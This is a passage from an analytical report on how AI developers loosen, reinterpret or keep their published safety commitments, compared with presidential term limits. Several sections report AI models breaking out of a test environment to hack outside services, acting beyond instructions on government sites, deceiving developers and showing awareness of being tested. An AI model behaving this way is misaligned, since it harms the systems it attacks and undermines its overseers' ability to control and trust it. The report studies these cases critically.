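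Developers published some account of their changes for eight of the twelve pairs. In those eight, 64 percent of the 392 material changes were silent by the strict measure and 30 percent by the lenient one. The other four pairs all came from xAI, which explained none of its revisions. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the rates to 71 and 43 percent.

A long explanation can still be incomplete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long, but Google DeepMind achieved the lowest strict rate, 48 percent, with a six-item list of 358 words. The most complete account is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has published one for every revision since version 2.2 except the largest, version 3.0.

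Developers can also change a framework without giving it a new version number. Meta published its framework in February 2025 and had replaced the file by late March. The new text no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced models' capabilities.

### Mostly weaker, and less openly so

Among changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one respect and stronger in another. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70 percent. If we include the 173 commitments that developers added, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes.

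Developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Developers therefore seem to mention the affected area about as often for both kinds of change, but they are less likely to explain what they did there when they weaken a commitment. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may just be more eager to describe what they have added.

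The gap is uncertain because only 54 strengthenings came with any account. The statistical test behind it also treats changes within one revision as independent, which exaggerates its precision. But the gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs.

The study's biggest weakness is that only Zhu and a set of language models classified the changes. Claude models made the first pass and did the later checks. Zhu, whose own hypothesis was being tested, wrote the rules and settled the disputes. When two other Claude models classified a sample of fifty changes, they mostly agreed with Zhu on whether a change was material, but their agreement on whether the developer had announced it fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also wrote the policy that supplied 42 percent of the changes used to calculate the two rates.

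When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent and so deserves much less trust. Both rates count each commitment separately. They fall to 49 and 20 percent if we instead count sections of a document and treat a section as announced when the developer announced any change in it. Nobody has measured other industries in the same way, so we don't know whether AI developers are unusually bad at announcing changes.

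### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic has twice loosened its 2023 commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, softened the commitment for cases where a model needed stronger safeguards that were not yet ready. Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that were faster or simpler but gave the same level of assurance.

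In the changelog, Anthropic described version 2.0 as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That description was defensible, because the policy still contained a pause requirement. Even version 2.2, from May 2025, required the company to stop training a model if it became as capable as one that needed the next security standard and that standard was not yet in place. But Zhu found no mention in Anthropic's account of the revision that the company had given itself an alternative to pausing.

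Anthropic removed the unilateral pause in Version 3.0, released in February 2026, and this time explained the decision at length. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still commits Anthropic to delay, but only in certain situations.

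| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those rivals' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
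| Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival has adopted a much better safeguard, which it could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model here is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. The first commitment to delay applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead, and the second when all of its close rivals are careful. Neither applies in a close race with at least one careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. Anthropic also judges for itself which situation it is in, and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure.

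Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a Risk Report, published every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals. It describes the goals as public targets it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments. It met at least one of them early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months before the target date, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. Anthropic had set that goal with "moderate confidence" of reaching it, so meeting it is weak evidence of how the company would handle goals that require a sacrifice.

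### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic's public explanation was mostly about its rivals. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic's argument was that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar doubts that one company could slow down without help from regulators.

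Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a different main reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the old rule was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. The policy's higher danger levels seemed to require protecting model weights against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no realistic way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, potentially for years. Concluding that a model had reached them would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, although he doesn't think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls.

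Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have convinced anyone else. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections against misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time. A company that paused meanwhile might look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

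Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy worked best when it set an ambitious but achievable goal. Making Claude harder to trick into helping with weapons required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. They cooperated largely because Anthropic had announced the goal publicly and would have been embarrassed to miss it. He thinks this kind of embarrassment can still motivate people without the threat of a pause, though he isn't certain.

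### What the critics answer

Critics can use Karnofsky's own evidence against him. If staff felt pressure to find that a model was below the threshold, they must have thought the pause commitment might constrain the company. A developer could have relieved that pressure by giving the decision to outsiders with less to lose. Version 3.0 moves towards this by requiring external review of Risk Reports, but only for highly capable models whose reports Anthropic has significantly redacted, and the reviewers have no veto.

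Another objection is that competition is exactly what a pause commitment should withstand. Karnofsky replies that he never wanted one company to slow down while others raced on. When he and METR proposed such policies in 2023, they suggested an escape clause for that case. A developer that used it was supposed to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe, and that its own systems were contributing to an immediate risk of catastrophe. Karnofsky now thinks that language was too strong. Version 3.0 requires a disclosure that is easier to write and much less likely to alarm anyone. A developer in that position has to discuss its rivals in a Risk Report, along with its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

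One way to judge the change is to ask whether the Anthropic of 2023 would have approved it knowing what the company knew in 2026. The behaviour of rivals probably doesn't settle this, because Anthropic had foreseen it, and Karnofsky himself calls the lack of regulation old news. Unclear test results are a better reason. Karnofsky admits that in 2023 he overestimated how clearly tests would show when a model had become dangerous. This could justify replacing a rule that depended on such tests, but it doesn't explain why the replacement had to demand less in a close race between developers.

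Karnofsky also says that Anthropic changed the rule early because changing it just before it required a pause would have looked worse, and he thought that moment might come fairly soon. Presidents who lift a term limit years before it would remove them gain the same advantage.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he still promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say what would convince the company of that.

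### Promises that depend on rivals

Even before version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, developers had made some promises conditional on what their rivals did. Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had warned in earlier policies that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with high or critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI disclosed this in its changelog and promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, acknowledge any adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

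OpenAI's conditions for weakening its safeguards may not constrain it much. Suppose three developers' safeguards block 95, 90 and 40 percent of dangerous requests. The first could lower its rate from 95 to 50 percent and still be more protective than the third. It could also argue that the overall risk had hardly changed, since attackers can already use the third developer's model. That argument fails if the first developer's model is much more capable, because attackers would then gain capabilities they could not get elsewhere.

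Under OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's new policy, one careless rival can release everyone else from their stricter promises. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken collectively in this way, because several developers now measure their own risks against those of competitors. In 2025, Google DeepMind also began allowing itself to consider, when making deployment decisions, how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

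Meta loosened its policy without referring to rivals. In 2026 it changed its rule for models that reach the "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and stated the change in its changelog. The difference is smaller than these headings suggest, because the new rule still requires safeguards that reduce the risk to a moderate level before release.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all retreated from their pause pledges even as industry leaders publicly called for a pause. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index called the retreat "moving goalposts" and wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They still gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, the best grade in that category, and Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+. A developer can drop its best-known promise and still have a better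 policy than its competitors, particularly if those competitors promised less.

### Who decides what a promise means?

A developer can also loosen a promise by interpreting it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul frameworks, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the model without safeguards against it acting contrary to OpenAI's intentions. The group argued that the framework required those safeguards for a model at this level.

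OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combine high cybersecurity capability with the ability to work alone for long periods. Indirect tests and its own experts' judgement suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so in OpenAI's view it had kept its promise and complied with the law.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, since a model that can't work alone for long is less able to cause serious harm by itself. But OpenAI wrote the rule, chose the tests and decided what the rule meant while it had a product to release. If it had clarified the wording before the model reached the threshold, outsiders could have judged the new rule separately from the product.

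Anthropic has faced a milder disagreement over a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026 was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research a week earlier, on 8 July. It published a redline of its main policy, but in the changelog of a companion document it mentioned the revision without explaining whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach. A no-benefit rule would have avoided this problem by applying the old threshold to models already in training.

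On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which the company based this decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This gives some support to Karnofsky's claim that a company will find it easier to admit a danger if the admission doesn't automatically trigger a pause. Without an automatic pause, the admission also now obliges the company to do less.

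### The military bans

Between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their technology, according to the Future of Life Institute. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. It presented the new policy as a clearer version of the old one, but journalists noticed the deletion. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors, although the models' general terms of use prohibited military applications.

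Google adopted its list of forbidden AI applications in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract. It removed the list, including the ban on weapons, in February 2025. Its executives cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead the technology's development. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which later brought it into conflict with the Pentagon.

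These bans were far clearer than most capability thresholds. Anyone could understand Google's promise not to build AI for weapons and see, without a difficult test, that the company had withdrawn it. Clarity helps protect a term limit because legislators, judges and protesters can agree on when to resist. It does much less to protect a company's promise if the people who notice the breach can neither vote on it nor appeal to anyone with the power to stop it. Google's employees won the promise in 2018 but could not keep the company from dropping it in 2025.

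### How similar is this to what presidents do?

Developers have used close equivalents of at least three of the presidents' methods, and a looser equivalent of a fourth.

| Presidents' method | Nearest equivalent among developers | Where the parallel is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | Anthropic removes its unilateral pause; Google deletes its list of forbidden applications | A president usually needs votes from people outside his own office |
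| Adopting a new constitution | Anthropic rewrites its whole policy and moves some security commitments to another document | A new policy has no count of terms to restart |
| Having a court reinterpret the limit | OpenAI reads its framework as not requiring certain safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | No separate body makes the ruling |
| Delaying elections | Anthropic in 2024 lengthens one of the intervals between full risk assessments from three months to six | A late election keeps a president in power, while a late test matters only if a model has become dangerous in the meantime |

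A complete rewrite makes a policy's commitments harder to track. Elkins argued that citizens must relearn their constitution's limits each time it is replaced, and people who monitor AI developers face a similar problem. For example, Anthropic's commitments on security audits partly survive in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, but Zhu found nothing in the company's account of version 3.0 of its policy pointing readers to that framework. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that the framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei defended both the framework and version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility.

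The biggest difference between AI developers and presidents is that a company can usually amend its promises alone. Fifteen of the forty attempts by presidents to amend a limit failed, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer need only persuade the board, not win a public vote. If a board refused to loosen a promise, outsiders would probably not hear about it, so we can't calculate a success rate for developers as we can for presidents.

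Amending a policy can still take considerable effort. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in February 2025, and it took a year. He rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, though he would prefer the process to be somewhat easier. A rule that takes a year to change could stop a company from dropping a promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient. But this delay came from the people involved, and the written procedure doesn't guarantee that the next revision will take as long.

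The procedure also gives outside critics little time to organise. Opponents of Zimbabwe's term extension had more than four months between the bill's publication and the president signing it. Anthropic, by contrast, promises to publish a new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect. Some people saw version 3.0 privately in advance, but the public first saw it on 24 February 2026, when it was already in force.

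## When has an AI developer kept a promise that cost it something?

The clearest case is from February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use its models. The Pentagon responded by excluding those models from its systems, the heaviest penalty in any of the cases discussed here. OpenAI also held models back in August and September 2026, but it had good reasons to do so regardless of what it had promised.

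### What counts as keeping a costly promise

A promise has constrained a developer if the developer made it beforehand, gave something up to keep it, and would probably have acted otherwise without it. The last condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe the same company facing the same choice without the promise. The best substitute is to look at what similar companies did and what else the company stood to gain by keeping its promise.

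| Decision in 2026 | Did the developer promise this beforehand? | Was it costly? | Would the developer probably have acted otherwise without the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps its limits on military use | Yes, in its contract terms | Yes, it lost Pentagon business and spent months in court | Uncertain, because its leaders may simply believe in the limits |
| OpenAI slows work on its Astra model | Yes, in its Preparedness Framework | Moderately, in delays and computing power | Partly, since a hack by its own agents gave it another reason |
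| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Only in general terms | Moderately, since it lost a planned release | Probably not |

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security customers, but they still ruled out two uses of Claude: spying on Americans en masse and waging lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its history of the dispute from a later court opinion. Under that wording, Anthropic would have no say over any legal use the military made of its models.

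Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later his chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The restrictions also covered defence contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work.

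The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed about the government's conduct. In August a federal judge in Northern California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The Pentagon nevertheless affirmed its ban on Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, on 3 September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

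On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, a ruling that Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. The August decision did not prevent Anthropic's exclusion because the two rulings concern different legal grounds. Anthropic said it disagreed with the appeals court's ruling and was considering further review.

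Anthropic had clearly made its promise beforehand, and keeping it was expensive. The loss was probably greater than the $200 million contract, which doesn't include what defence contractors would have paid to use Claude on Pentagon projects.

It is less certain that Anthropic refused because of its promise. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military uses by then, without facing a public ultimatum. This suggests that another developer in Anthropic's position might have given way. But Anthropic's leaders may simply object more strongly to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance than their rivals do, in which case they would have refused even without written limits.

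Anthropic was willing to change some of its promises. On 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, the company published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Within three days, it had also refused to loosen another well-known promise.

Several differences between the two promises could explain this. Keeping the pause commitment might have stopped Anthropic's main business for years, while the Pentagon was only one customer. The military limits were also easier to understand than a capability threshold, and Hegseth's deadline would have made a retreat obvious. Finally, Anthropic could rewrite its own policy with its board's approval. The military limits were already in its terms, so Anthropic could keep them by doing nothing, and the Pentagon needed its consent to remove them.

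The military limits are also an unusual kind of self-restraint, because they restrict the customer at least as much as the developer. Anthropic gave up revenue but kept a say over how the military used its technology, so someone who worries mainly about AI companies becoming too powerful might not count this as a company limiting its own power. A pause is a more direct test of self-restraint, because the developer itself has to stop.

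### OpenAI slows down Astra

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to "halt further development" if a model reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, pointed out a gap in the promise at the time. OpenAI had not yet worked out what the safeguards at the Critical level should be, and the wording required it only to specify them before it resumed development. A halt could in principle last only as long as it took to write a standard. A separate passage did require safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk during development, but OpenAI's leadership would decide whether they were good enough, with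 oversight from a board committee.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, along with four other services. Over the following weeks OpenAI slowed its work in several steps.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July hack | Paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
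| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was at the Critical level, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
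| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development as the framework required. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development because of safety concerns.

But the two-week pause was probably not an example of OpenAI keeping this promise. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as a response to the Hugging Face hack, in which Astra played no part. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the pause to July, before OpenAI had the test results that raised concerns about Astra.

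The framework's main effect came on 7 August, when OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that fell short of its new security requirements (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Work that met the requirements continued.

OpenAI could argue that it was not yet obliged to halt fully, because it had not concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. It reached that conclusion on 1 September, after putting stronger safeguards in place, and released the model two days later, so the formal finding caused no further delay. OpenAI did act on early warning signs without waiting for certainty, much as Karnofsky had recommended for if-then commitments. But a developer that decides for itself when a threshold has been reached can also wait to announce the finding until it is ready to proceed.

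The slowdown did cost OpenAI something. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored activity. Experts told Forlini that investigating the hack had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power, but that expense resulted from the accident, and OpenAI would have had to pay it whatever its framework said.

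OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. After its agents attacked other companies, it needed to secure the systems in which it trained them. TechSpot noted that the August announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In an interview with TIME that month, quoted in ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026), Altman admitted "missteps" and said people were "pretty negative on AI".

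A comparison with Anthropic gives some reason to think the promise mattered anyway. Anthropic was also preparing a public offering and had also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But it had given up its unconditional pause commitment, and in August it insisted that its safety measures were strong enough for it to continue, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. OpenAI still had a halt rule, and it slowed down. The comparison covers only two companies, though, and they may have acted differently because OpenAI's incident was more serious or Anthropic's safeguards were better.

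OpenAI slowed down even though its closest rival did not pause. Anthropic had argued that a single developer should not be expected to do this, but OpenAI's slowdown lasted weeks, while the pause Karnofsky feared might have lasted years.

OpenAI may not keep the halt rule after its first use. On 18 August it said it was rewriting the framework, now that its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. It said it wanted a broader approach that would extend beyond the existing framework, so the new version could be stricter. But OpenAI was reconsidering the rule just as the rule began to constrain it.

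### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that Jain described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back.

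OpenAI had only vaguely promised something like this. Four weeks earlier, in *Path to Astra*, it had called for "a willingness to slow down" when protections were insufficient. Jain's "bar" was not a published threshold. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was still working on a framework to codify its practices for training models safely. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra and kept the test results to itself, outsiders would have struggled to show that it had broken a promise.

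The decision came at an awkward time, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models (Jackson 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). But OpenAI did not lose its whole investment, because it planned to build later versions on the same underlying model. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

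OpenAI might well have shelved the model even if it had promised nothing. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, and businesses might not trust it with their systems. The company was also under unusual scrutiny. Days earlier it had paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months, after disclosing that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. Releasing a model that caused another incident could have been very damaging.

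Politics may also have played a part, since the announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House. But Trump was not asking for a slowdown, and had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Jackson doubts the more cynical theory that OpenAI wanted to make its technology look impressively dangerous. He thinks many people in the industry sincerely fear what they are building. He also points to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which would make the announcement a poor way to excite them.

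The bar may also have applied only to new releases. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, for instance by inventing identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret. At the start of the month, OpenAI had called the model its most aligned to date. Withdrawing a model that customers already use would test a company's restraint more than delaying a new one.

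### How customers, investors and the press reacted

A promise is easier to keep if other people reward the company for keeping it. Reactions in 2026 were mixed, and some of the clearest were punishments for restraint.

Customers can push in either direction because they want different things. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits and cut Anthropic off when it didn't get them. The users who threatened to leave OpenAI in September wanted a better model sooner. Such threats are easy to make, and Jackson gives no figure for how many users left. Even so, they suggest why a pause is difficult for a company with close competitors. Voters disappointed that a popular president has stepped down can't get the same president elsewhere, but an impatient AI customer can switch to another product within minutes.

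Investors have not reacted consistently either. Jackson's evidence from September suggests that talk of danger worried them, yet Anthropic's shares rose sharply when Amodei announced the training delay in November. Investors may have seen the delay as a sign of careful management, or as a small cost for a company that was doing well. These two reactions don't show whether investors generally reward or punish caution.

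Press coverage has made changes to promises more visible. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, Axios reminded readers that Anthropic had rolled back its own pause commitment in February. Such comparisons could make a company regret breaking its word. But journalists sometimes present restraint as a defeat. Another Axios headline described OpenAI as having blinked first in a standoff. Jackson gave OpenAI credit for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but argued that no private company should make such decisions alone.

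Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge shows that a developer can break a promise and face only limited punishment. Anthropic was criticized, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still gave its framework the top grade, and customers and recruits who care about safety may also have seen no better alternative.

### Can employees enforce a promise?

Employees are better placed than customers to notice a broken promise, and a developer cannot easily replace its best researchers. Employees had some influence at OpenAI in September. Beaumont attributes the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns that the company's researchers had raised.

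On 9 October 2026, less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

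The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

It is unclear from the public accounts who was right. A company with dangerous technology has a legitimate reason to control sensitive information, and a researcher can break confidentiality rules with good intentions. But OpenAI also had an interest in what outside evaluators learned about it. If the researchers' account is correct, the company removed people who were helping outsiders check its work. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the case shows that employees who deal with outsiders depend on confidentiality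 rules that the company writes and interprets.

What the remaining employees believe may matter more than the facts of the case. A researcher who thinks a model is unsafe but expects to be fired for telling an evaluator has more reason to stay silent, even if OpenAI would have tolerated the disclosure.

Employees are weaker enforcers than the politicians who have stopped presidents. Zambia's President Chiluba needed the votes of legislators who opposed giving him a third term. OpenAI's researchers have no vote on whether to release a model, and the company can dismiss them. They can resign, but when the leaders of the Superalignment team did so in 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team. Employees have more power when many act together, as Google's did in 2018, or when the company cannot do the work without them.

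A formal channel to outsiders could reduce the risk for individual employees who speak to them. In November OpenAI began a pilot in which four organisations, including METR, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the arrangements include protocols for discussions with employees and for resolving disputes. An employee who answers an assessor's question under an agreed protocol has a better defence than one who must guess what the company allows. But the pilot is also voluntary, and too new to show whether employees will speak freely.

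### How much do audience costs explain?

Anthropic's two decisions in February are consistent with audience costs, the damage a developer suffers for publicly breaking its word. A developer facing these costs would keep a promise if doing so hurt it less than a public reversal, and drop the promise if keeping it hurt more. Losing the Pentagon's business was probably a much smaller sacrifice than a pause lasting years. Giving in to Hegseth's deadline would also have been easier to recognise as a broken promise than a long policy revision, so the audience cost of giving in was probably higher.

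However, a simpler possible explanation for the same decisions is that Anthropic's leaders keep the promises they still believe in. Karnofsky had come to think the pause commitment was a mistake, and Amodei evidently did not think the same about the limits on weapons and surveillance. Telling the two explanations apart would require a case in which a developer's leaders wanted to drop a promise and kept it only because of how people would react. Such cases may exist, but companies have little reason to admit to them.

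OpenAI's decisions are even harder to attribute to audience costs. Fear of another accident, pressure from legislators and the coming share sale all gave it reasons to be careful. People would have blamed OpenAI for a second hack even if it had never promised anything, so that blame would not be an audience cost.

The best evidence for audience costs is a less dramatic case in which, by Karnofsky's account, fear of embarrassment got Anthropic's teams to strengthen the company's protections against misuse. The teams made a real but modest sacrifice, and the company did not have to stop building its main product.

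## Can ownership and board rules hold a company to its promise?

A company can give outsiders legal powers that its employees lack, such as choosing directors or blocking a release. OpenAI put its business under the control of a nonprofit, and Anthropic created a trust that can choose most of its directors. These arrangements have had some effect. For example, OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models. But neither company has fully met the standard behind Zimbabwe's no-benefit rule, because people who would gain from weaker controls still have some power to weaken them.

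### How a company gives power away

A company's directors hire and fire its chief executive, and its shareholders normally elect the directors. A company can separate that vote from ownership by creating a special class of share. Suppose a firm has 100 ordinary shares, which carry the profits, and one special share, which elects the board. Someone who buys all 100 ordinary shares gets all the profits but cannot choose any directors.

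If the ordinary shareholders can vote to cancel the special share, its holder keeps power only until they object to how the holder uses that power. A company that wants to bind itself must therefore also forbid changes to the share without the holder's consent, and make sure that the holder's own interests don't favour consenting too easily.

### OpenAI's first structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founders worried early about one person controlling advanced AI. In a 2017 email quoted in Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk, another founder, against a structure in which he could "become a dictator" if he chose to.

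OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it, a commitment that critics call stop-and-assist. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for stop-and-assist would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

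Few promises by an AI developer would require a greater sacrifice, since OpenAI would have to stop competing. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough, how close it is to building AGI and who is ahead.

In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit company controlled by its nonprofit board to raise money from investors. It capped what investors could earn. The earliest outside investors could receive at most $1 billion on a $10 million investment. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which would therefore receive most of the wealth if AGI made OpenAI extraordinarily rich.

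### The board that fired Altman

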